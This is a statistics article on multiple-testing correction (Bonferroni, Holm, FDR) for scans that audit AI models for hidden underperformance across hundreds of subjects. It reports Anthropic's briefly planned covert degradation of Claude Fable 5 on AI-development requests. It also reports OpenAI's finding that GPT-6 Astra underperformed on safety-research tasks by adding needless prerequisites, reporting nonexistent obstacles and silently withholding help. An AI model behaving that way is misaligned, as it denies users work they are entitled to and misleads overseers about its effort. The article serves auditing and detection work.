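# False discovery control when scanning hundreds of subjects for AI underperformance

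## How a scan of hundreds of subjects produces false alarms

A subject scan is an audit that looks for subjects on which an AI model underperforms by running the same test on every subject in a fixed list. The auditor asks the model questions on subjects such as organic chemistry, contract law and compiler design, and records how often it answers correctly or refuses to answer. The auditor then compares each result with a baseline, the performance expected on that subject if nobody had degraded the model there. A long list will yield some results that look bad even for a model with nothing wrong with it, because each score depends partly on which questions the auditor happened to draw. False discovery control is the branch of statistics that limits how many of these false alarms end up among the reported findings.

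### A change too narrow for an average

Someone might want to run such a scan because a developer can make a model less effective on certain subjects without telling users. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the large language model Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, which reports the developer's safety and capability tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card's first version. In it, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests about frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing chips for machine learning. It listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations while it runs) and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this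 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The hidden version lasted about a day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic apologized on June 10 and said that flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quoted at length a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining the original choice. The statement said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a developer can aim an invisible one more narrowly and catch fewer innocent requests. For auditors, a narrower target means that fewer questions in any general test will fall within it.

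Criticism of the safeguard began with a paragraph in Anthropic's own system card, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). No audit had uncovered the safeguard. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, an average score would almost certainly not have revealed the change. Suppose an auditor's questions resembled real traffic, with 3 in every 10,000 falling under the safeguard. Even if the model failed all of those, its average accuracy would drop by at most 0.03 percentage points, and the auditor would need more than ten million questions to have a good chance of distinguishing that drop from random variation. A benchmark with no questions on AI development would show no drop at all.

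Averages can absorb much larger changes than this. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding tasks in command-line environments. Fable 5's visible safeguards sent 20.9% of its trials to Opus 4.8, and it scored 84.3%. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights but not those safeguards, scored 88.0%. So a switch of model in a fifth of the trials went with a gap of 3.7 points. (Opus 4.8 is good at these tasks, at 82.7%, which is part of the reason the gap is small.)

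An auditor has to check subjects one by one to catch a narrow degradation, and has to check a great many if they don't know in advance where a provider might have intervened.

### Testing one subject

For each subject, the auditor starts from the null hypothesis that nothing is wrong, meaning that the model's accuracy on the subject is no lower than the baseline. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) sets up the search for patterns in a model's behavior in the same way. One of its example nulls is that a model exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time when it summarizes a famous novel. If the data are hard to reconcile with the null, the auditor rejects it. In a subject scan, rejecting the null flags the subject, and the flag is a false alarm if nobody degraded the model's performance on that subject.

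The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as bad as the one the auditor saw. A valid p-value must satisfy P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1 when the null is true. The auditor chooses a significance level α beforehand and flags the subject if the p-value is at or below it. At a level of 5%, a subject without any degradation has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. The test is one-sided when only underperformance counts against the null.

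A low false-alarm rate is of little use if the test also misses real problems. Power is the probability that the test flags a truly degraded subject. It rises with the number of questions and with the size of the deficit, which is how far accuracy falls below the baseline or, for refusals, how far the refusal rate rises above it.

In this example, an auditor scans 300 subjects with 200 questions each, for a total of 60,000 questions. The model's true accuracy is 10 percentage points below the baseline on ten subjects and equal to the baseline on the other 290. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.16 points per subject for n = 200 questions and an accuracy p of about 72.4%. The example treats the baseline as known exactly, although choosing it is a separate problem. It also uses the normal approximation, treats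 the subjects as independent, and applies the same standard error to all of them.

At a one-sided 5% level, the auditor flags any subject whose measured accuracy is more than 1.645 standard errors, or 5.2 points, below the baseline. An intact subject is flagged 5% of the time. A degraded subject's measured deficit varies by chance around its true value of 10 points, and the auditor misses the subject only if the measured deficit is below 5.2 points, about 1.5 standard errors less than the true deficit. That happens 6.5% of the time, so the power is 93.5%.

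The ten degraded subjects lower the average over all 60,000 questions by only a third of a point. That is 1.8 times the standard error of the average, so a test of the average at the 5% level would detect this drop 57% of the time. Even then, the auditor would not know which subjects were responsible.

The test on each subject looks good because it wrongly flags 5% of intact subjects and detects more than 90% of degraded ones.

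### The same test three hundred times

The expected number of false alarms is the number of intact subjects multiplied by the significance level. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the calculation for 60 tests at the 5% level, which produce 3 false positives on average when there is nothing to find. In the running example, 290 intact subjects tested at the 5% level produce 14.5 false alarms on average, and the ten degraded subjects produce 9.4 true flags. The auditor can therefore expect about 24 flagged subjects, 61% of which are false alarms.

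| Expected number of subjects | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.5 (false alarms) | 275.5 | 290 |
| Degraded | 9.4 (true flags) | 0.6 (missed) | 10 |
| Total | 23.9 | 276.1 | 300 |

The auditor sees only the bottom row and cannot cleanly separate true flags from false ones by the size of the measured deficit. The unluckiest of 290 intact subjects will typically show a deficit of about 9 points, close to the true 10-point deficit of a degraded subject.

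At the 5% significance level, the scan flags 5% of intact subjects on average, but 61% of the flags it raises are expected to fall on intact subjects. Reading the significance level as the chance that a flag is mistaken can therefore be off by a factor of twelve. The gap is this large because intact subjects outnumber degraded ones by 29 to 1. If only one of the 300 subjects were degraded, about 94% of the expected flags would be false alarms; if a hundred were, about 10% would be. The auditor does not know how many subjects are degraded, and the significance level is the same however many there are.

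A scan from another field falls at the favorable end of this range. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared the acceptance rates of 146 research topics with the pooled rate and found 59 differences significant at the 5% level. If no topic differed from the pool, chance would produce about 7, so it probably accounts for at most about an eighth of the 59. The same procedure would be badly misleading if only a handful of topics were unusual.

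Suppose that nobody degraded the model on any subject. The expected number of false alarms is still 300 × 0.05 = 15, and the probability of having none is 0.95 to the power of 300, about one in five million. The auditor will almost certainly find subjects on which the model appears to underperform.

These last probabilities hold only if the subjects are independent, and real subjects may not be. A bad batch of questions on cell biology might also hurt the score in genetics. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated the effect on a small scale, with four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and a test on each of the six possible pairs. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 26.5%. In the simulation it was 19.2%, because tests that share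 a model tend to err together. Dependence of this kind doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, which stays at 14.5 in the running example, but more scans have very few and some have a great many.

Asking more questions does not by itself reduce the number of false alarms. If the auditor quadruples the questions to 800 per subject, the standard error halves and the cut-off moves from a deficit of 5.2 points to one of 2.6. But 5% of intact subjects still cross it, so the scan still yields 14.5 false alarms on average. The extra questions increase power, which was already high. To get fewer false alarms, the auditor must also make the cut-off stricter, which gives up some of that power.

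Some evidence suggests the problem is as bad in practice as in theory. Madras and colleagues tested methods in which a language model searches for behavior patterns in another model and reports what it finds. Without statistical correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false on average, depending on the method. The 61% in the running example falls within that range. The figures do not carry over directly, because the search was looser than a subject scan: the searching model generated its own hypotheses as it went along.

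### Two error rates for a whole scan

The significance level describes a single test, so statisticians describe a whole scan with error rates defined on the table of outcomes above. V is the number of false alarms in a scan, S is the number of true flags, and R = V + S is the total number of flags. These counts vary by chance from scan to scan, and the table gives their expected values.

The family-wise error rate, or FWER, is the probability that the scan produces at least one false alarm:

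FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of flags that are false alarms, with the share set to zero when the scan flags nothing:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The "max" only serves to avoid dividing by zero. In the running example, without correction, the FWER is practically 100%: the chance that all 290 intact subjects escape a flag is about one in three million. The FDR is about 60%. (It comes out slightly below the 61% above because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages.)

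An auditor who holds the FWER to 5% can say that the whole list of flags is probably free of mistakes. Holding the FDR to 5% supports only the weaker claim that about one flag in twenty will be mistaken, on average over many scans, and any particular list may have a larger share of mistakes. The FDR is never larger than the FWER, so limiting the FWER also limits the FDR. The two rates are equal when no subject is degraded, because every flag is then a false alarm and the share of false alarms is 1 whenever anything is flagged.

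The choice between limiting the FDR and limiting the FWER can greatly affect how many results remain significant. Of the 59 topics that were significant before correction in the peer-review analysis, 49 remained significant after a correction that limits the FDR to 5%, and 19 after one that limits the FWER to 5%. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction and 3 after limiting the FWER.

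An auditor may also leave the results uncorrected and make weaker claims about them. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, did not correct its tests jointly across nine domains, so it treats patterns across the domains as descriptive. That is a defensible way to report an exploration, but uncorrected results would not justify telling a provider that its model is degraded in a particular subject.

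### Accusing wrongly and missing a real degradation

In the running example, an auditor who publishes the uncorrected list accuses the provider of more than a dozen degradations that do not exist. The provider can retest the named subjects, show that most of them are fine, and cast doubt on the rest, including the nine or so where the auditor was right. These accusations are also serious, because an unannounced deficit may look like deliberate concealment. Anthropic has faced claims of this sort beyond the Fable 5 episode. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company denied having trained Claude to sabotage users' work.

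A scan can also miss a real degradation. Users then keep relying on answers that are worse than they need to be, with no reason to check them. The harm can be large for those affected even when it is tiny on average. The original Fable 5 safeguard affected 0.03% of Anthropic's traffic. If all of those requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and every organization sent equal traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of those organizations' requests. Organizations differ in size, so the true figure could be very different, but the average understates what a specialist user might lose.

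With a fixed number of questions, reducing false alarms increases the number of degraded subjects missed, and vice versa. If the auditor tightens the level from 5% to 1%, the expected number of false alarms falls from 14.5 to 2.9, while the expected number of degraded subjects missed rises from 0.6 to 2.0. At the 1% level, about 27% of the expected flags are false. An auditor who never flags anything has an FWER and an FDR of zero but misses all ten degraded subjects. Whether the 1% level is better than the 5% level depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed degradation, which can't be determined from these figures.

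Madras and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their experiments. When they applied a correction to the language-model searches to limit the FDR, the share of false findings fell to around their 10% target, but they also made 36% fewer true findings on average for the same number of queries.

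## Turning a model's answers into one test per subject

An auditor cannot compare raw accuracy across subjects, because some subjects are harder than others. A model may answer 90% of the questions on European geography correctly and 60% of those on algebraic topology without being degraded in either. If the true accuracies of intact subjects had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 46 of the 290 intact subjects in the running example would be more than 10 points below the average because their questions are hard. A degraded subject with easy questions could have average accuracy and go unnoticed.

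The peer-review analysis described earlier could compare each research topic with the pooled acceptance rate because it only tested whether acceptance rates differ between topics. An auditor already knows that a model's accuracy differs between subjects, so they have to work out how well the model should have done on each one.

### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is an earlier version of the same model. The auditor asks both versions the same questions and looks for subjects where the newer one does worse. But developers retrain models for many reasons, and a version that improves at coding may unintentionally get slightly worse at poetry. Announced policy changes will also look like degradation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.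 A scan against the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, might flag a few biology subjects for that reason alone. OpenAI also reported in the card that the newer model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, so the two versions may differ more on a test than in ordinary use.

Comparing a model with an earlier version can also hide a degradation. If the new version would otherwise be 10 points better in every subject, a subject that the developer degraded by 10 points will look unchanged.

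Published scores are a poor substitute for running the earlier version again. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9% in later versions of OpenAI's announcement. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in the same article that the system card omits even the number of test items for an internal benchmark on hallucination. A score of 58% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 items and 1.6 points with 1,000. Without the number of items, an auditor can't tell whether a drop of 4 points is more than sampling noise.

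The audited provider does not control a baseline model from another developer, but developers make different choices. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of refusals by ten models, found that xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a critical flyer or poem about a government. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of these requests even for countries where such criticism is legal in practice. With Grok as the baseline, Claude would look degraded on politics, although the two companies may just have different policies.

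An auditor can also predict a model's accuracy on each subject from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest form of item response theory, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(b − θ)). The auditor estimates the difficulties from other models' answers and the ability from the audited model's answers across all subjects. Because θ is the same for every subject, a model that is naturally good at law and mediocre at chemistry will look degraded at chemistry.

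Suppose the errors in these predicted baselines have a standard deviation of 4 points. Combined with the sampling error of 3.16 points, this gives a total error of √(3.16² + 4²) = 5.1 points. An auditor who overlooks the prediction error and keeps the cut-off at a deficit of 5.2 points will get about 45 false alarms instead of the expected 14.5. Asking more questions per subject would not fix this, because it reduces only the sampling error.

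The remaining option is to give the same model the same task under a neutral framing and use the result as the baseline. This comes closest to isolating a cause, and OpenAI used it in late 2026.

### The same code under two descriptions

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra worked badly when they used it for safety research. It added needless prerequisites, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The safety tasks might just have been harder, so OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings OpenAI published on November 4. The versions in each pair differed only in their variable names, function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI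 used a hidden rubric to measure how much of the work Astra completed.

Astra completed about 10% of the rubric items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap, according to the passages of OpenAI's report that thezvi quotes. Sol's result matters because the rewording might have made the safety versions more confusing, in which case Sol would probably have done worse on them too.

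Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded explicit refusals. According to IT之家, the gap was 6 points overall, 5 points without those refusals, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded runs in which the model's written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. That last exclusion makes the comparison less reliable, because the doubts arose during the runs and may well have arisen more often under one framing than the other. The remaining runs may therefore involve different tasks under the two framings.

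Neither thezvi nor IT之家 gives the number of tasks or a standard error, which both matter for judging a gap of this size. The number of tasks matters more than the number of rubric items, because a model that gets stuck on a task will miss many of its items. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average gap of 6 points would be three standard errors with 156 tasks, but less than one with 10 tasks.

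OpenAI also examined its employees' everyday use of Astra for coding. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, the model's reasoning expressed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The two groups of requests were not matched, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work involved. A subject scan would be unlikely to detect behavior this rare. With 200 requests at a rate of 0.25%, the auditor would have only a 39% chance of seeing even one case.

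Comparing a question with a neutrally framed version detects only underperformance that the framing triggers. If a provider's filter reacts to the technical content of a request, it will act on both versions and there will be no gap between them. Rewording also can't disguise many subjects, since a question about synthesizing an ester is about organic chemistry however the auditor words it.

### A paired test on the deficit

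Whichever baseline the auditor picks, the comparison is sharper if both sides answer the same questions. Suppose that a baseline model and the audited model answer 200 questions on one subject with these results:

| | Audited model right | Audited model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 115 | 30 | 145 |
| Baseline wrong | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

On 160 questions the two models do equally well or equally badly, and these questions cancel out. The deficit depends on the other 40. Write b for the number that only the baseline gets right, c for the number that only the audited model gets right, and n for the number of questions. The estimated deficit is

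d = (b − c)/n = (30 − 10)/200 = 10 percentage points.

To find the standard error, give each question a score D of 1 if only the baseline is right, −1 if only the audited model is right, and 0 otherwise. The deficit is the average of these scores. Since D² is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is the share of disagreements, q. The variance of D is therefore q − δ², where δ is the true deficit. Under the null hypothesis δ is zero, so the standard error is

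√(q/n) = √(0.20/200) = 3.16 points.

This matches the standard error in the running example, where p(1 − p) was also 0.20. The example can now keep its numbers without assuming a known baseline, provided that the two models disagree on 20% of the questions. For a degraded subject, the exact formula gives 3.08 points, a difference small enough to ignore. Measuring the baseline this way requires another 60,000 answers from the baseline model. If the two models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error would have been 4.47 points.

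The test statistic is the deficit divided by its standard error, with q estimated from the observed disagreements. This simplifies to z = (b − c)/√(b + c), which is 20/√40 = 3.16 for the table above. The one-sided p-value is about 0.0008.

### Few questions and rare refusals

The normal approximation behind that p-value becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. McNemar's exact test avoids it. If the two models are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in m = b + c tosses:

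p = Σ C(m, k)/2^m, summed over k from b to m.

For 30 out of 40, the exact test gives 0.0011, close to the approximate value. The difference matters more when ten disagreements split 8 to 2. The normal approximation gives 0.029, so the auditor flags the subject at the 5% level, whereas the exact test gives 0.055 and the auditor does not.

Public benchmarks often have few questions per subject. SuperGPQA, released in 2025, is one of the broadest, with 26,529 questions in 285 graduate-level disciplines. That is an average of 93 per discipline, less than half the 200 in the running example. With disagreement on 20% of the questions, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the power to detect a 10-point deficit at the 5% level is about 70%, compared with 93.5% for 200 questions. A discipline with only 50 questions would produce around ten disagreements. The exact test would then need a split of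 at least 9 to 1 to reach significance, which is a deficit of 16 points.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued that the usual error bars are too narrow for benchmarks of this size. In the extreme case where a model gets all 50 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. They recommended Bayesian intervals and other methods designed for small samples.

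The same test works for refusals. The auditor sends identical requests to the model and the baseline, and b counts the requests that only the audited model refuses. Refusals of ordinary questions are rare, so the exact test is usually the right one. Suppose the baseline refuses 2 of 200 requests and the audited model refuses 9, including one that both refuse. Then b is 8 and c is 1, and the p-value is 0.02. The audited model's refusal rate is only 3.5 points higher. A difference that small would be well within the noise for accuracy, but refusal rates are much less noisy when both models comply with nearly every request.

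The auditor must also decide how to treat a refusal in the accuracy test. Counting it as a wrong answer makes an open policy of refusing look like a loss of ability. Leaving refused questions out could hide a real problem if the model refuses the questions it would have got wrong. Reporting separate tests for accuracy and refusal avoids some of this confusion, but each subject then contributes two tests to the scan.

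### Questions and answers that are not independent

The formulas above assume that each question provides separate evidence. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or including near-copies of the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. The auditor adds up the deviations D − d within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, and divides by n² to get the squared standard error. If deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up rather than cancel, and the standard error grows. Miller found that it could more than triple on popular benchmarks.

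For clusters of equal size m in which any two scores have correlation ρ, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose each subject's 200 questions consist of 40 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.25. The variance then doubles, and the standard error becomes 4.47 points. An auditor who ignored the clusters would flag 12% of intact subjects (about 35 false alarms) instead of 5%.

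Repeated answers to the same question also provide less evidence than new questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an auditor may ask each question K times and average the results. This reduces the random variation in the answers but leaves the variation between questions:

SE² = (variance between questions + variance within questions/K)/n.

If each source contributes half of the 0.20 variance in the running example, asking every question five times lowers the standard error from 3.16 to 2.45 points. An auditor who treated the 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate questions would report a standard error of 1.41 points, which is too low.

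The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, faced this problem on a larger scale. In March 2026 it sent ten models seven requests about four targets in each of ten jurisdictions, repeating every request five times. Only the names in a request changed from one target to the next. Five of the jurisdictions, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Excluding technical failures, the study had 13,524 responses.

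The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The design allowed 2,000 responses to such requests on each side. If all of them were independent, the gap would be about 15 standard errors. The Oversight Board instead fitted a mixed model, a regression that lets the refusal rate vary by model, jurisdiction and target, and estimated an effect of 3.7 standard errors. The odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1.

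The interval is wide because the study's main comparison has only ten jurisdictions, however many responses there are for each. A cruder check supports a similar conclusion. The restrictive jurisdictions had the four highest refusal rates and the sixth highest, with Taiwan in fifth place. Only two of the 252 ways to choose five jurisdictions out of ten produce a ranking at least this lopsided, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

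On the study's other requests, the models refused to give opinions 41% of the time for both groups, and refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. This makes it less likely that they were generally more reluctant to discuss Saudi Arabia or China. But a subject scan that used this design, with the permissive average as the baseline, would probably flag Taiwan. The study classes Taiwan as permissive, so a restrictive law could not be the explanation.

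### Deficits too small to matter

Two models are almost never exactly equal on any subject, so an auditor who asks enough questions will flag trivial differences. The auditor flags a true deficit of 1 point about 9% of the time with 200 questions and 93.5% of the time with 20,000.

A tolerance margin deals with this by changing the null hypothesis. The auditor tests whether the deficit is larger than some value δ₀, chosen before seeing the results, and uses z = (d − δ₀)/SE. With a margin of 3 points in the running example, the cut-off at the 5% level moves from 5.2 to 8.2 points. Subjects with no deficit then produce about 1.4 flags instead of 14.5, and the power against a 10-point deficit falls from 93.5% to 71.5%. (The coin-toss version of McNemar's test no longer applies directly, because the expected split of the disagreements now depends on how many there are.)

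A stricter significance level would also reduce the number of flags, but a 3-point margin makes each flag more useful because it supports the claim that the deficit exceeds 3 points. The margin also gives some protection against a flawed baseline. If the baseline is never more than 3 points too high, the test keeps its stated false-alarm rate.

### When all subjects move together

A new version can score lower in every subject because it uses a different answer format that the grading software misreads, or because it is a slightly weaker model. If this lowers every subject's score by 3 points relative to the baseline, the ordinary test flags 24% of the 290 subjects that were not specifically degraded, or about 70 of them. If a shift instead raises every score by 3 points, the test produces few false alarms, but its power to detect the ten degraded subjects falls to 71.5%.

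Smaller movements of this kind make the results for different subjects correlated. Subjects share skills, so a model that has become worse at algebra will lose points in physics and economics too. They may also share questions, a grader, a system prompt or a safety filter. If the auditor runs the audited model on Monday and the baseline on Friday, a temporary fault on Monday will affect every subject scanned that day. The auditor can avoid this last problem by mixing the subjects and both models in random order.

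Even a weak correlation has a large effect on a scan of 300 subjects. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of measured deficits is equivalent to a shared shift with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected number of false alarms is 23 if the shift is 1 point upward and about 6 if it is 1 point downward. An auditor typically has only one scan, so they cannot rely on the average of 14.5. Some corrections for multiple testing tolerate such correlation better than others.

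Subtracting the median deficit from every subject removes a shared shift. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, proposed a more general remedy, the empirical null. In theory, the z-values of intact subjects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron instead estimated the mean and standard deviation from the middle of the scan's distribution of z-values, where nearly all subjects should be intact. A simple version estimates the mean μ₀ with the median and the standard deviation σ₀ with the interquartile range divided by 1.35. The auditor then computes each p-value from (z − μ₀)/σ₀.

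This adjustment would help with the difficulty-adjusted baseline whose predictions were off by 4 points. Its z-values have a standard deviation of about 1.6 because the total error is 5.1 points and the auditor assumed 3.16. After the adjustment, the cut-off rises from 5.2 to 8.4 points and the expected number of false alarms returns to roughly 14.5. The power drops to 62%, which fairly reflects the baseline's limited precision.

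The method works only if most subjects are intact. If a provider degraded every subject by 10 points, the empirical null would be centered on a 10-point deficit and no subject would stand out. Auditors should therefore report the overall shift alongside the flags. The method also needs many subjects to estimate the middle of the distribution. Twenty are too few, but 300 give a decent estimate.

### Graders that err more on some subjects

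Software or another language model usually grades the answers, and it makes mistakes. If its error rates are the same for the audited model and the baseline, the mistakes only shrink the measured deficit. For example, a grader that marks 3% of right answers wrong and 3% of wrong answers right reduces a 10-point deficit to 9.4 points.

Grading mistakes that affect one version more than the other are much worse. Suppose the new version writes chemical formulas in a notation that the grader often fails to recognize, so the grader rejects 8% of its correct chemistry answers and 2% of the baseline's. At an accuracy of 72.4%, this creates a false deficit of 4.3 points. Neither the median nor the empirical null will remove it, because the problem is specific to chemistry.

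The Oversight Board tested its refusal classifiers on 390 responses that two people had labeled independently. It found 97% accuracy, with five errors in each direction and no significant pattern in the errors. This is reassuring for the average over five jurisdictions, but each jurisdiction had only about 39 responses and one error, too few to rule out a classifier that makes twice as many mistakes on one country as on another. Before accusing a provider over a single subject, an auditor should have people regrade that subject's disagreements without knowing which model wrote which answer.

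### Wrong baselines and unknown motives

Corrections for multiple testing limit false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by a wrong baseline. If the baseline for an intact subject is 10 points too high, the test will flag that subject as often as it would flag a real 10-point drop, with a typical z-value of 3.2. Quadrupling the number of questions would raise the z-value to 6.3, which would still be significant after any of the usual corrections. Some of the smallest p-values in a scan may therefore come from the subjects with the worst baselines.

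A small p-value also doesn't show that anyone intended the deficit. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the refusals came from training data, alignment methods or deliberate restrictions, and it warned that the models' own explanations are unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes claimed that it doesn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made one in all five attempts for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles.

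OpenAI did not determine the cause, even with far better access to Astra than an outside auditor would have. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost zero to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and that in certain tests one of the automated graders used in that training scored covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and full effort. Subtracting the weight changes from one fine-tuning dataset eliminated the gap, but OpenAI could not establish that either the grader or the dataset was responsible. It found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation.

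## Bonferroni, Holm and other limits on any false alarm

Once the auditor has a valid p-value for every subject, the simplest way to handle hundreds of tests is to make each one stricter. The methods in this section do this to limit the FWER, the chance of any false alarm, but in a scan as large as the running example they miss most of the degraded subjects.

### The Bonferroni rule

To keep the FWER at or below α in a scan of m subjects, the auditor flags a subject only if its p-value is at most α/m. The proof takes one line. If m₀ of the subjects are intact, each has a probability of at most α/m of producing a false alarm, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

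FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

This bound, known as Boole's inequality, holds whether or not the events are independent, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the subjects are correlated or how many are degraded. Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that the true FWER is well below α when many of the null hypotheses are false or when the tests have strong positive correlations. In those cases the rule is stricter than necessary.

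If the auditor knew that the subjects were independent, they could use the exact level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), but for 300 subjects this only raises the cut-off from 0.000167 to 0.000171. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that two false alarms this rare almost never happen together, so adding up their probabilities double-counts very little. A substantially looser cut-off requires positive correlation between the tests.

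The auditor can also multiply each p-value by m and compare the result, called the adjusted p-value, with α. In the previous section, one subject had 30 disagreements against the audited model and 10 in its favor, which gave a p-value of 0.0008. In a scan of 300 subjects, its adjusted p-value is 0.24, so the auditor does not flag it, despite a measured deficit of 10 points.

### The cost in the running example

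With 300 subjects and α = 5%, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.05/300, or one in 6,000. This corresponds to a z-value of 3.59 and a measured deficit of 11.3 points. The true deficit of the degraded subjects is 10 points, so the auditor flags one only when chance makes it look worse than it is. (The measured deficits of flagged subjects are therefore exaggerated, which a later section deals with.)

On average the auditor flags 3.4 of the ten degraded subjects, compared with 9.4 without a correction. The expected number of false alarms falls from 14.5 to 0.05, and the probability of having any is just under 5%. Smaller deficits almost disappear:

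| True deficit | Power at the 5% level | Power with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 47% | 2% |
| 10 points | 93.5% | 33.5% |
| 15 points | 99.9% | 88% |
| 20 points | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

This is too strict for an auditor who wants to know which subjects deserve a closer look, although a later section considers when such a rule is justified.

The rule is much better at detecting that at least some subjects have degraded. It has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of the ten degraded subjects, while the test on the overall average has a 57% chance of detecting a problem.

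To get back to 93.5% power, the auditor would need about 520 questions per subject instead of 200, or 156,000 in total. Adding subjects reduces power less than one might expect, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly. In a scan of 3,000 subjects, the cut-off would be ten times as strict, but the required deficit would rise only from 11.3 to 13.1 points.

Subjects with few questions are a bigger problem. In McNemar's exact test, the smallest possible p-value with 12 disagreements is 1/2¹², or one in 4,096, which is above the cut-off of one in 6,000. A subject with 12 or fewer disagreements can therefore never be flagged, even if the audited model loses all of them. A discipline with 50 questions and a disagreement rate of 20% would typically have too few disagreements. To be flagged for refusals, the audited model would likewise have to refuse at least 13 requests that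 the baseline accepts, with none the other way round. On 200 requests, that is a rise of 6.5 percentage points.

### Holm's step-down procedure

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can only flag more. The auditor

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the smallest with α/m, and flags that subject if its p-value is at or below this cut-off;
3. compares the next with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on;
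4. stops at the first p-value above its cut-off, and flags neither that subject nor any after it.

Here is a scan of five subjects at α = 5%:

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | flag under both |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | flag under Holm only |
| 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | flag under Holm only |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.025 | no flag; Holm stops |
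| 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.05 | no flag |

The last subject gets no flag although 0.040 is below 0.05, because the procedure has already stopped.

Holm never flags fewer subjects than Bonferroni because its cut-offs start at α/m and then rise. If a subject's p-value is at most α/m, all smaller p-values are too, so Holm flags those subjects first and then flags this one.

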